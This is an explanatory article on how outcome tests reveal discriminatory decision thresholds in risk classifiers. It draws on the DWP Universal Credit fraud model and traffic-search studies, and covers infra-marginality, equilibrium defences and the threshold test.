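# Outcome tests for discriminatory thresholds in AI classifiers when group membership is partly unrecorded

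## What the outcome test compares and what a discriminatory threshold is

The outcome test is a statistical test for discrimination that compares how often decisions of one kind turn out to be right in different groups, such as how often approved borrowers repay or police searches find contraband. If searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, the usual interpretation is that officers search Black drivers on weaker suspicion. The economist Gary Becker proposed the test, and researchers have since applied it to lending, policing, hiring, publishing and elections. Auditors can make the same comparison for a classifier, software that sorts people into categories such as "high risk" and "not high risk".

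An auditor can have outcome data for a classifier without knowing which groups many of the flagged people belong to. For example, the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a classifier to flag requests for advances of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, that have a high risk of fraud. A member of staff checks each flagged request and approves or declines it, so DWP knows how often flagged requests are declined. But it does not know the race, sex or disability of many of the people flagged, because claimants may skip the equality questions. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, reports that the share of flagged claimants who had given a usable answer was below the 70% that the department requires for such an analysis. The only protected attribute (a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment)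 that DWP tested was age, which it could work out from dates of birth. The same problem may soon affect other decisions. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) describes another model, on trial in November 2026, that would help select Universal Credit claims for review.

The outcome test can show that a deployed classifier holds groups to different thresholds when a protected attribute is missing for some of the people audited, but only under conditions that the auditor has to argue for. Even when everyone's group is recorded, a gap in outcomes between groups may reflect how risk varies within them rather than different thresholds (the problem of infra-marginality). When group membership is missing for some people, the gap may also be unknown, because those people may differ from the rest. The evidence is strongest where the gap remains under every plausible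 assignment of those people to groups and where something else, such as the rate of flagging or the results for people close to the cut-off, also suggests different thresholds.

### Becker's argument

In *The Economics of Discrimination*, first published in 1957, Becker argued that a group that discriminates lowers its own real income along with the minority's. An employer who turns away productive workers from a disliked group, for example, gives up the profit they would have brought in. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) quotes the book as saying that a biased decision maker "must act as if he were willing to pay ...". If so, the loss should be visible in the results of the decisions, and an investigator can look for bias there without knowing the decision maker's motives.

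Becker gave the best-known application much later, in a passage on mortgages in the printed version of his Nobel lecture. Studies of the time compared approval rates for white and minority applicants with similar incomes and credit histories. Comparing decision rates is now called a benchmark test, and its weakness is that the bank may know things about applicants that the researcher does not. Becker (1993), in *Nobel Lecture*, called comparing approval rates the wrong procedure and proposed asking whether loans to minorities are more profitable than loans to whites. A discriminating bank accepts white applicants who are barely profitable and rejects Black applicants who would be equally profitable. The bank should therefore earn more, on average, from the Black borrowers it accepts.

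The same reasoning works for a fraud check, with the sign reversed. Suppose stopping a fraudulent request saves £400 and holding up an honest one does £600 of harm. Flagging a request is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud is at least 60%, since at that point the expected saving (0.6 × £400) equals the expected harm (0.4 × £600). An official who cares less about delays to one group might flag its members at 45%. Flagging a member of that group whose risk is 50% then loses £100 on average. The bias appears in the records as extra flags that found no fraud.

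This argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that success rates can stand in for profits. Becker wanted to compare profits, taking interest rates and repayment histories into account. Most later work compares success rates, which can replace profits only if a right decision brings the same benefit in every group and a wrong one brings the same loss. The second assumption is that the outcome and the decision are tightly linked. Canay and colleagues consider a bail judge who weighs the risk that a defendant will commit a crime before trial against the burden of detention. They show that the test is valid if the judge acts as though following a cut-off rule, with a cut-off that may depend on the judge and the defendant's race but on nothing else that is hidden from the researcher. If the judge also gives weight to a defendant's job or family, and the researcher cannot see it, the test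 can find bias in an unbiased judge or miss it in a biased one, even when those other considerations have nothing to do with race. A classifier with a fixed cut-off seems better suited to the test than a judge in this respect, because only the score determines the flag.

### Notation, and which way a gap points

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, set the model out formally. Each person belongs to a group G, either 0 or 1. The decision D equals 1 if the decision maker acts (searches, flags, lends) and 0 if not. The outcome Y equals 1 if the event of interest occurs, such as the borrower repaying or the request proving fraudulent. The decision maker does not know Y in advance but has some information X, and from it estimates the risk

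R = P(Y=1 | X).

"Risk" is a neutral word here, so for a loan it means the chance of repayment. A group's risk distribution is the distribution of R among its members. The decision maker acts on a member of group g exactly when R is at least t_g, the group's decision threshold. Discrimination, in Becker's sense, means that t_0 and t_1 differ. This is a double standard because two people with the same risk can receive different decisions based on their group.

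Nobody outside the decision maker's head can observe t_g directly. The outcome test looks instead at the hit rate,

P(Y=1 | D=1, G=g),

which is the share of people given the decision for whom the predicted outcome proves true. For a classifier this is the positive predictive value, also known as precision; DWP's term is the "true discovery rate". Under the threshold model the hit rate equals the average of R among members of the group with R at or above t_g. Raising the threshold drops the lowest-risk people from that average, so the hit rate goes up, and lowering it lets in weaker cases, so the hit rate goes down. This is the whole basis for reading thresholds from hit rates. It is also where the reading can go wrong, because Becker's reasoning concerns marginal cases, the people at or very near the threshold, while the hit rate averages over everyone past it.

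What a gap in outcomes between groups suggests depends on whether the decision hurts or helps the person. Searches and fraud flags are burdens, so if flags on one group prove right less often, that group probably faces discrimination in the form of a lower threshold, which lets its members be flagged on weaker grounds. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) define police bias against Black drivers as searching them at a lower probability of contraband than officers require for white drivers. A loan is a benefit, so if one group's borrowers repay more often, the lender has probably discriminated against that group by setting a higher threshold for it. This is easy to get backwards because a high repayment rate looks like good news for the group.

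DWP's figures for age are an example of the burden case. Compared with claimants aged 35 to 44, those aged 55 to 65 were 2.80 times as likely to be flagged, and flags on them were 0.58 times as likely to be right. By Becker's reasoning, the lower hit rate suggests that the classifier flags older claimants on weaker grounds. DWP concluded that the model was working less well than expected for some age groups and said it would retrain it.

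DWP's rule for reading these numbers differs somewhat from Becker's. It counts a result as "good" when the two ratios move in the same direction. Staff received flags on couples' claims 0.83 times as often as on single people's claims, and those flags were right only 0.24 times as often. DWP called the ratios consistent because both are below 1. An outcome test would treat the low hit rate as a sign of a lower bar for couples, whatever the rate of flagging. The low flag rate is a reason to doubt that conclusion, but it doesn't make the low hit rate evidence of fair treatment.

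In DWP's analysis, a flag counts as correct if a member of staff then declines the request. The department tries to keep that judgement independent by not showing staff the risk rating, not telling them that the classifier produced the referral, and giving them a mix of high-risk and control cases. Even so, Y records a staff member's decision, not whether fraud occurred. If staff were too ready to decline requests from one group, they would push up that group's hit rate and make a low threshold look like a high one.

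### One cut-off, two effective thresholds

A classifier usually has one cut-off for everybody, but it can still hold groups to different standards. The cut-off applies to a score, whereas the threshold in Becker's argument is a probability that something is true of the person. A score can be read as that probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that among people with a score of 0.6, say, 60% have the outcome. A score can be calibrated for one group but not another, so the same cut-off can correspond to a different probability for each.

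Write S for the score and c for the cut-off. The effective threshold for group g is the true frequency of the outcome among its members exactly at the cut-off:

t_g = P(Y=1 | S=c, G=g).

Take a fraud classifier with a cut-off of 0.6. In group A, 60% of people with that score are committing fraud. In group B the score runs too high, and only 45% are. The software treats everyone who scores 0.6 alike, and yet it flags members of group B at a risk that would leave a member of group A alone. Of 100 people exactly at the cut-off, the classifier wrongly flags 40 in group A and 55 in group B. Now suppose the score overstates group B's risk by 15 points all the way up, and that flagged people in both groups have scores averaging 0.75. The hit rates come out at 75% and 60%, and the outcome test correctly picks out the group with the lower threshold. (Had the numbers described loan repayment, the lower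 effective threshold would have favoured group B.)

The miscalibrated score in this example is an error of prediction and involves no dislike of group B. Becker's theory began with prejudice and describes what economists call taste-based discrimination. Canay and colleagues point out that prediction errors can be empirically indistinguishable from taste. That would be a serious defect in the test if a person were on trial for bias, but it matters less for a classifier, at least if the aim is to find out whether groups face different thresholds and not why. The error may still have a human origin. DWP trains its model on the results of past advances, and if past staff had been too quick to decline requests from some group, the scores could reproduce that pattern. A later audit that also took staff decisions as the truth might then miss it.

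How much an auditor can check depends on access. An outside auditor typically knows whom the classifier flagged, what the checks found and, where someone recorded it, which group each person belongs to. That is enough to calculate hit rates and flag rates. An inside auditor also has the scores and the cut-off, and can count how many people in each group who scored between 0.60 and 0.62 turned out to be fraudulent. This comes close to measuring the effective thresholds directly instead of inferring them from an average. In DWP's case, the public has outside access at best. The department's transparency record for the classifier, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in December 2025, confirms that the output is a probability of fraud, but DWP withholds the architecture, the development data and how often it uses the tool.

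### Unequal rates, unequal errors and the law

A double standard is one of several things people may mean when they call a classifier discriminatory. They may mean that it flags one group more often, which is a difference in decision rates, P(D=1 | G=g). Or they may mean that it makes more mistakes about one group, for instance by flagging a larger share of the group's honest members. That share is the false positive rate, P(D=1 | Y=0, G=g). It differs from the hit rate, which is the share of a group's flagged members who are guilty.

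These can differ completely. For example, a classifier might apply a single 50% threshold to correct estimates of fraud risk for two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 500 people have a 70% risk and 500 have a 10% risk. In group B, 200 have a 70% risk and 800 have a 10% risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50% | 50% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |
| Hit rate | 70% | 70% |
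| Share of honest people flagged | 25% | 8% |

The outcome test correctly finds no double standard here. Yet group A gets two and a half times as many flags, and an honest member of group A is about three times as likely to get one. A designer generally can't equalise both flag rates and error rates when the outcome is more common in one group. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) works through a case in which 33% of one group and 10% of the other have the outcome. If a classifier catches the same share of true cases in both groups and wrongly flags the same share of the rest, it can flag both groups at the same overall rate only if those two shares are identical, which means it does no better than chance. Unequal flag rates or error rates may well matter to the people affected, but they don't by themselves show that the classifier applies different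 thresholds to the two groups.

American law draws a different distinction, between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a formally neutral rule that falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification. In employment cases, the employer can defend the rule by showing that it is job-related and a business necessity. British law makes a broadly similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. An April 2025 order directed US federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules, but it did not change the statutes or court precedents.

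Setting a separate cut-off for each race would be disparate treatment, and is closest to the case of Becker's biased lender. A single cut-off on a score that is miscalibrated for one group also produces unequal thresholds, but the rule is neutral on its face, so a claim would more naturally allege disparate impact unless someone chose the faulty score on purpose. A disparate-impact case normally begins with unequal decision rates. If the group that bears the heavier burden also has a lower hit rate, that burden could be harder to justify. Unequal error rates define neither doctrine, although a claimant might offer them as evidence of harm.

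Some disparate treatment doesn't affect the thresholds. An officer might use a driver's race to sharpen an estimate of risk and then apply the same threshold to everyone. Economists call this statistical discrimination. US law bars it in police searches except in narrow circumstances, such as when there is a specific suspect description, but Simoiu and colleagues note that their test, like most in the field, is designed to detect only taste-based discrimination. Lenders who practised redlining ignored good evidence of individual creditworthiness to justify refusing minority applicants. A lender can also do this while applying the same threshold to every applicant, using estimates based on the remaining information, which is why Gaebler and Goel suggest looking at what information a decision maker has left out.

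The answers can differ for a single classifier, as they do for nationality in the DWP model. A British watchdog for the rights of European citizens looked into complaints about the model, and IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records its assurance, after seeing classified material, that nationality is not among the risk factors. That assurance concerns only disparate treatment. As for effects, DWP's figures show that the classifier flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Flags on non-UK nationals were 0.97 times as likely to be right, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so the outcome test gives no sign of a lower threshold for them. But because hit rates were about equal and non-UK nationals were flagged more than twice as often, they also received more than twice as many mistaken flags per request.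 The median delay for requests that staff went on to approve was one day.

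## When equal hit rates do not mean equal thresholds

DWP's flags were right about equally often for UK and non-UK nationals, but hit rates alone do not establish whether a classifier applies the same threshold to two groups. A hit rate averages over everyone past the threshold, so two groups can have equal hit rates under different thresholds, or unequal hit rates under the same one. This is true even when an auditor knows everyone's group and outcome.

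### A false alarm and a missed double standard

Simoiu and colleagues use traffic searches to illustrate the false alarm. In a slightly altered version of their example, white drivers have either a 5% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 5% or a 50% chance, and officers can easily tell which drivers are higher-risk. Officers apply the same threshold to everyone, searching any driver whose chance is above 10%. They therefore search only the higher-risk drivers in each group, and the hit rate is 75% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers. An auditor who had only these hit rates would wrongly conclude that officers search Black drivers on weaker suspicion.

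The outcome test can also make the opposite error and miss a real difference in thresholds. Suppose group A has some drivers with a 10% risk and some with a 20% risk, and officers search its members above 15%. They search only the 20% drivers, so the hit rate is 20%. Group B has equal numbers of drivers at 10% and 30%, and officers search its members above 8%. They search everyone, so the hit rate is also 20%. The test finds no difference, but officers search drivers with a 10% risk in group B and not in group A. If group B has 1,000 drivers, officers search 500 people whom they would not have searched in group A, and 450 of them are carrying nothing.

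### Why the hit rate depends on more than the threshold

Since the hit rate is the average of R among people with R at or above t_g, it splits into two parts:

hit rate = t_g + average excess,

where the average excess is how far the risk of the people searched lies above the threshold, on average. The two examples then look like this:

| | Threshold | Average excess | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
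| False alarm: white drivers | 10% | 65 points | 75% |
| False alarm: Black drivers | 10% | 40 points | 50% |
| Missed double standard: group A | 15% | 5 points | 20% |
| Missed double standard: group B | 8% | 12 points | 20% |

The gap in hit rates between two groups is the gap in their thresholds plus the gap in their average excess over those thresholds. Becker's argument depends on the gap in thresholds, but only the total can be estimated from the data. A larger sample makes that estimate more precise but doesn't separate the two parts.

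The excess depends on the shape of the risk distribution above the threshold, which partly reflects how well the available information separates people. A fraud classifier with long records for one group and thin records for another might give very high scores to many fraudulent requests from the first group but only middling scores to those from the second. Flags on the second group would then be correct less often, even with the same cut-off and perfect calibration. DWP's low hit rate for claimants aged 55 to 65 could have arisen this way, though it could equally reflect a lower effective threshold.

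The same problem can arise when risk varies continuously, rather than dividing drivers into two types. Gaebler and Goel draw smooth risk distributions for two groups of loan applicants and apply a single threshold, a 50% chance of repayment. Borrowers in one group repay 71% of the time and borrowers in the other 64%. Because a loan is a benefit, the outcome test would wrongly suggest that the lender had held the first group to a stricter standard. Equal average risk would not solve the problem, because the results depend only on the part of the distribution past the threshold. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) includes a simulation of two populations with the same average risk, one of which has more people at the high end. A single threshold still produces more detentions and more false positives in that population.

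Even together, decision rates and hit rates cannot show which group faces the lower threshold without a further assumption. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which officers search 71% of "red" drivers and 64% of "blue" drivers, and find contraband on 39% and 44% of those they search. In the first, the threshold is 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, so the officers discriminate against red drivers. In the second, it is 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so they discriminate against blue drivers. The situations also differ in the spread of risk among blue drivers, which is much wider in the second. Simoiu and colleagues consider such a difference an ordinary possibility. They suggest, for example, that if innocent members of one group expect mistreatment, they may act nervously, which makes them harder to tell from the guilty.

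Simoiu and colleagues also think they have found a real case in Raleigh, North Carolina. Police there searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. The outcome test would indicate bias against white drivers. The threshold test, a statistical model that estimates thresholds and risk distributions together, put the search threshold at 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which indicates bias against Black drivers. One reason to believe the model is that searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common per stop for Black drivers as for white drivers. Those searches succeed far more often than others, so a larger share of them would raise the hit rate for Black drivers whatever the threshold. But the model also relies on assumptions, and Simoiu and colleagues concede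 that it is hard to know for sure which test better describes Raleigh.

Average and marginal hit rates are sometimes similar. Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, studied speeding stops by Texas highway troopers. For a given place and time, which trooper makes a stop is close to random. Troopers who searched twice as often found contraband about twice as often, so their additional searches were about as productive as their first ones. This is probably because troopers seemed unable to tell which of the drivers they were willing to search were more likely to be carrying contraband. Average and marginal hit rates are less likely to be similar for a classifier, because its purpose is to rank people. If people who score 0.9 are riskier than people who score 0.6, the average flagged person is riskier than the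 marginal one.

In lending, an outcome test can compare profits instead of default rates, as Becker originally proposed. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, point out that a lender who refuses everyone with more than a 10% risk of default would generally see different default rates in different groups, even without discriminating. But if the lender also charges each borrower an interest rate that matches their risk, every loan should earn about the same expected return, so the average return is a fair guide to the marginal one. This comparison can also fail. The lender they audited aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, so a group with riskier borrowers could have been more profitable without facing a double standard. Searches and fraud flags have no interest rate to adjust, so their returns can't be evened out in this way.

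### The equilibrium defence

The best-known attempt to rescue the simple test relies on people changing their behaviour. Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, treat searches as a game between police and drivers. A driver who carries contraband gains u if no search takes place and loses j if one does, while a driver who carries nothing gets zero. If police search drivers of this type with probability γ, carrying is worth (1 − γ)u − γj on average. It breaks even when

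γ = u / (u + j).

Police value each find at 1 and subtract t_r, a number between 0 and 1, for each search of a driver of race r. A search is worthwhile to them when the chance of finding contraband is above t_r, so t_r is their search threshold. The officers are prejudiced if t_r differs by race.

If one type of driver always carried contraband, police would always search that type, and those drivers would stop carrying because it was no longer worthwhile. If another type never carried any, police would ignore them, and carrying would become attractive. Behaviour is stable only when neither side has a reason to change, which happens when each type of driver carries contraband with probability exactly t_r and police search each type at the rate that makes carrying break even. Every driver of race r then has the same risk, so the average excess is zero and the hit rate equals the threshold.

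For example, suppose police think a search is worthwhile if it has at least a 30% chance of finding contraband. One type of driver stands to gain $100 from a delivery and lose $400 if caught, and so breaks even at a search rate of 20%. Another stands to gain $400 and lose $400, and breaks even at 50%. Police search the second type two and a half times as often, yet both types carry contraband 30% of the time. Individual drivers need not choose at random for this to happen. Drivers of the same type may differ slightly in what they stand to gain, so that carrying is worthwhile for 30% of them. A researcher can therefore conclude from equal hit rates that the police are not prejudiced, despite very unequal search rates and without knowing anything else the officers saw. This makes the model attractive, because the researcher rarely has that information.

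Knowles and colleagues applied the test to 1,590 searches by Maryland State Police on Interstate 95 between January 1995 and January 1999. Black drivers made up 63% of the people searched, but only about 18% of motorists in an earlier study for the Maryland branch of the American Civil Liberties Union. Police found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers and 32% of searches of white drivers, so the test did not reject the hypothesis of no prejudice against Black drivers. The rate for Hispanic drivers was 11%, which implies prejudice against them in this model, though there were only 97 such searches.

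Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in a paper also titled *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, object to the assumption that police can search any type of driver as often as they like. They suppose instead that police observe a given driver only with probability m. The search rate needed to make carrying break even then rises to u / (m(u + j)). For the driver who stands to gain or lose $400, with m at 0.3, the required rate is about 167%, which is impossible, so such a driver will always carry contraband and police will search on sight. The people searched now include some with a 100% risk alongside others near the threshold, so the infra-marginality problem returns. If one race has more of these committed carriers, equal hit rates can conceal prejudice against it. Dharmapala and Ross found that the Maryland data were consistent with prejudice against Black men, with no prejudice and with prejudice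 in their favour, depending on the equilibrium assumed.

The Maryland result also depended on the road. I-95 accounted for only about a third of the force's searches. Sanga (2009), in *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, looked at all 5,306 searches of white, Black and Hispanic drivers in the same period and found hit rates of 35.2%, 29.4% and 10.2%. Under the equilibrium model, those rates imply bias against Black drivers. The longer record, from 1995 to 2006, raises doubts about the model. Searches of white drivers found drugs 27.7% of the time on I-95 and 40.8% of the time elsewhere. If drivers had adjusted until risk was equal, and searches were equally burdensome for police everywhere, the two figures should match. That burden may well vary by location, and police may have behaved differently on I-95 because of a lawsuit about racial profiling there. Allowing for location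 removed about a fifth of the gap between Black and white drivers.

Texas provides more direct evidence. In 2014 the state moved large numbers of troopers to the border region in a well-publicised operation, and stops and searches rose dramatically. If drivers respond to the risk of a search, they should have carried less contraband, and the hit rate should have fallen. Feigenberg and Miller found that it hardly changed. They also found that some troopers were better than others at choosing whom to search, which would be impossible if all drivers were equally likely to be carrying contraband. So although marginal and average hit rates were similar in Texas, as the equilibrium model predicts, the model's explanation does not seem right.

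Persico and Todd, in *Using Hit Rate Tests to Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement*, defend the approach by extending it to officers with different prejudices and search costs, drivers with different reasons to offend, and drivers who can change some of the characteristics that attract attention. This addresses the complaint that officers and drivers are not all alike, but not the evidence that drivers barely respond, since the extended model still assumes that officers and drivers adjust to each other.

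### Could people respond to a classifier in this way?

The defence looks even weaker for most classifiers. The drivers in the model choose whether to offend, know how likely people like them are to be searched, and can change their minds before the next trip. A borrower who defaults after losing a job didn't choose to default. Benefit fraud is closer to the model because it is deliberate, but DWP doesn't publish enough for applicants to work out their chance of being flagged. An applicant who did learn what the classifier looks for might find it easier to change their answers on the form than to stop cheating. That would hide their risk without making it equal to anyone else's.

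A classifier with a fixed cut-off also behaves differently from the police in the model. Officers search each type of driver some of the time, at the rate that leaves those drivers indifferent, whereas the classifier flags everybody with a given score or nobody. People who knew that they would score just below the cut-off would not be deterred. Retraining the classifier on new outcomes might gradually move the system towards equilibrium, but only if people kept track of each change.

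An inside auditor can use the scores to check whether people's responses have equalised their risk. If they have, flagged people with a score of 0.9 will prove fraudulent no more often than those with a score of 0.6. If the hit rate rises with the score, the equilibrium argument does not apply. An outside auditor without scores has to rely on rougher evidence. For example, DWP's flags on couples were right about a quarter as often as its flags on single people. Under the equilibrium argument, that gap would imply a very large difference in thresholds, but it seems at least as reasonable to doubt that claimants' behaviour has equalised their risk.

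### Whether a more accurate classifier solves the problem

Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, prove that an accurate classifier has low infra-marginality, within a margin. However, they use the term for departure from a single threshold, not for the error in the outcome test. Their "degree of infra-marginality", η, is the share of people whom the classifier treats differently from an ideal rule that applies one threshold to everyone's true probability of the outcome.

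If ε is the classifier's error rate, their theorem is that

ε − δ ≤ η ≤ ε + δ.

The margin δ is the average distance between each person's true probability and the ideal rule's decision about that person, written as 1 or 0. This equals the ideal rule's error rate, so it depends on the population and the threshold, and improving the classifier cannot reduce it. Suppose everyone's true risk is either 10% or 90% and the threshold is 50%. The ideal rule is wrong about 10% of people, so a classifier with a 12% error rate must depart from the single standard for between 2% and 22% of them. If the risks are 40% and 60% instead, δ is 40%, and a classifier with a 42% error rate could depart from the standard for between 2% and 82% of people, a range too wide to guarantee much. In the simulated populations that Biswas and colleagues describe, δ ranged from 0.10, where most risks were near 0 or 1, to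 0.38, where they clustered around the threshold.

The margin also tends to be wide when the threshold is low, as it is in police searches. A driver with a 30% risk is well past a 10% threshold, but a search of that driver will find nothing 70% of the time. The result applies separately to each group, using the group's own error rate and margin, so high overall accuracy gives no assurance about a small group on which the classifier performs badly. Using the result requires objectively recorded outcomes for a representative sample of the population. Lenders see repayment only from the people they approved, and fraud investigators may check only the people the classifier flagged. DWP's control cases could help fill that gap if the department selects them at random.

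Even where these conditions hold, accuracy does not make hit rates a reliable guide to thresholds. In the false alarm above, officers apply a single 10% threshold to every driver's true risk. Their degree of infra-marginality, as Biswas and colleagues define it, is zero, but the hit rates are still 75% and 50%. At the extreme, a classifier that identified every case with near certainty would have hit rates close to 100% in both groups. The false alarm would disappear, but unequal thresholds would also have no effect for the test to detect, because thresholds of 30% and 60% would pick out the same people.

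### Discrimination that leaves equal outcomes

Even an auditor who gets round infra-marginality by comparing only marginal cases can miss some forms of discrimination, most simply because the records are biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, note that Black and white Americans who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, particularly for minor crimes such as low-level drug use. An audit that counts a prediction of reoffending as right when an arrest follows will then misjudge both groups. Suppose 60% of the people flagged in group A reoffend, but only 40% in group B, where the classifier flags people on weaker grounds. If police catch half of the reoffenders in group A and three-quarters of those in group B, the recorded hit rate is 30% in each. Looking only at people close to the cut-off would not help, because their records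 have the same fault. The best remedy is a better outcome measure. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention arrests for violent offences, which researchers believe are less prone to this bias.

Statistical discrimination, the use of race to improve an estimate of risk, can also escape the outcome test when it rests on accurate beliefs about a group. The beliefs are sometimes mistaken, as in several models that Onuchic (2023) reviews in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*. For an example with accurate beliefs, suppose officers search a car when its risk is at least 15%, and they judge risk by two signs. Out-of-state plates mean a 20% risk in either group. A rental car means a 20% risk for a driver from group A but 12% for one from group B. Officers who take group into account search every car with out-of-state plates, but search rental cars only when the driver is from group A. Their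 hit rate is 20% for both groups, so they pass the outcome test, even though they search one rental-car driver and not another who differs only in group.

The officers would fail the test if they ignored group membership. With equal numbers from each group, rental cars as a whole carry a 16% risk, so the officers would search all of them. If group B's searches were split evenly between the two signs, its hit rate would fall to 16% while group A's stayed at 20%. This is a double standard in terms of effective thresholds, since officers now search some members of group B at a 12% risk, but it results from treating drivers alike, as the law usually requires. The same conflict arises with real risk scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women typically reoffend less than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex tends to overstate women's risk, and some jurisdictions,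 including Wisconsin, use separate tools for women. Coots and colleagues found that leaving out race and gender skewed a lender's risk estimates, but US fair-lending law would bar the lender from including them.

An outcome test can miss racial discrimination even when the discrimination doesn't help officers find contraband. If a large pool of drivers of both races all have a 30% risk, an officer can search mostly Black drivers and still find contraband 30% of the time in each group. Becker's test detects discrimination by the contraband an officer forgoes, and this officer forgoes none. Feigenberg and Miller describe something similar in Texas, where troopers were about 160% more likely to search Black drivers than white drivers stopped at the same place and time. Under one standard set of assumptions, a comparison of marginal outcomes would have indicated no bias against Black drivers.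 Yet Feigenberg and Miller estimate that troopers could have searched all racial groups at the same rate and found more contraband with the same number of searches.

Finally, a decision maker can discriminate by ignoring information, as in redlining, where lenders judged applicants by their neighbourhood. Suppose a lender wants at least an 85% chance of repayment. In the East district, half the applicants have a 96% chance and half have a 60% chance, for an average of 78%. In the West district, half have a 96% chance and half have an 84% chance, for an average of 90%. A lender who looked at income and credit history would approve the 96% applicants in both districts and nobody else. A lender who looked only at the address would approve everyone in the West and no one in the East. If most Black applicants live in the East, many of them are denied loans they would have repaid, while white applicants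 in the West with an 84% chance are approved.

As long as Black and white residents of the same district have the same mix of risks, borrowers of both races repay 90% of the time and the outcome test detects no discrimination. The lender's scores are also perfectly calibrated, since 78% and 90% are the correct district averages for both races, so an inside auditor who checked the effective thresholds would find them equal. A comparison of approval rates would show the disparity, unless the auditor mistakenly adjusted for neighbourhood. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019) point out in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that such an adjustment would conceal the mechanism by which the lender discriminates. A designer could produce the same pattern unintentionally by overlooking an important predictor. To detect it, an auditor has to add the missing information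 and check whether the lender refused people in one group whom a fuller estimate would place well above the threshold. This requires individual records that outside auditors seldom have.

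## Repairs to the outcome test and how they perform

Researchers have tried several ways to separate a group's threshold from the shape of its risk distribution. Some fit a statistical model that estimates both. Others look only at marginal cases, whose average risk equals the threshold. Gaebler and Goel keep the simple hit rate in their robust outcome test, but draw a conclusion only when the decision rate supports it. Each method needs different data and relies on an assumption that the auditor usually can't fully check.

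### Estimating the thresholds with a model

For each race in each police department, an auditor knows only the search rate and the hit rate, not the search threshold, the average risk among the drivers stopped, or how widely that risk varies. Simoiu and colleagues could therefore construct two situations with identical rates but opposite discrimination. Their threshold test, which disagreed with the outcome test in Raleigh, makes up for the missing information by comparing many departments at once.

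The model assumes that each risk distribution is a beta distribution. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two settings, a mean φ and a number λ that makes the curve narrower as it rises. For drivers of race r in department d,

φ_rd = logit⁻¹(φ_r + φ_d) and λ_rd = exp(λ_r + λ_d).

The functions logit⁻¹ and exp keep the results within the possible range. The addition inside the brackets matters more, because it lets both race and department shift the average risk but requires the shift for race to be the same in every department. Thresholds can still differ for every combination of race and department. With four racial groups and 100 departments, the restriction on risk cuts the number of unknowns from 1,200 to 606, which is fewer than the 800 observed rates. The model also pulls estimates for departments with few stops towards the statewide average.

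Simoiu and colleagues fitted the model to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014. They left out stops where the driver's race was missing or listed as "other", which made up 1.2% of the state's records.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
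| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

Searches of Black drivers succeeded almost as often as searches of white drivers, but the model's estimated threshold for Black drivers was less than half as high. The estimated threshold for Asian drivers was close to that of white drivers, although the outcome test would suggest discrimination against them. In 42 of the 100 departments, search rates and hit rates led to opposite conclusions about whether police were discriminating against Black drivers or white drivers. The model estimated a lower threshold for Black drivers in nearly every department.

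To check these results, Simoiu and colleagues replaced race with the day of the week or the season, and the thresholds came out nearly equal, as they should. The racial gap remained when they let thresholds vary at random from stop to stop, and when they analysed each year, time of day, age group and sex separately. It also remained when they counted only searches that officers justified by probable cause, a stricter legal standard. The estimated thresholds were then 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. The direction of the gap is therefore fairly stable, but its size depends a lot on which searches are included.

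These checks can't show whether the model's main assumption is right. The model reproduces the observed search rates to within about 0.1 percentage points and the hit rates to within about 3, but a model with the wrong thresholds could do the same. If police in some cities stop Black drivers on much weaker grounds than police elsewhere do, the average risk of the Black drivers they stop would be unusually low. The model doesn't allow the effect of race on risk to vary by city, so some of this difference might appear in its estimates as a difference in search thresholds. Simoiu and colleagues found that broader priors (the starting assumptions about which values are plausible) did not change their main results. Even so, Gaebler and Goel (one of the method's inventors) describe the method as sensitive to the exact form of the model and note that the data alone do not determine its estimates.

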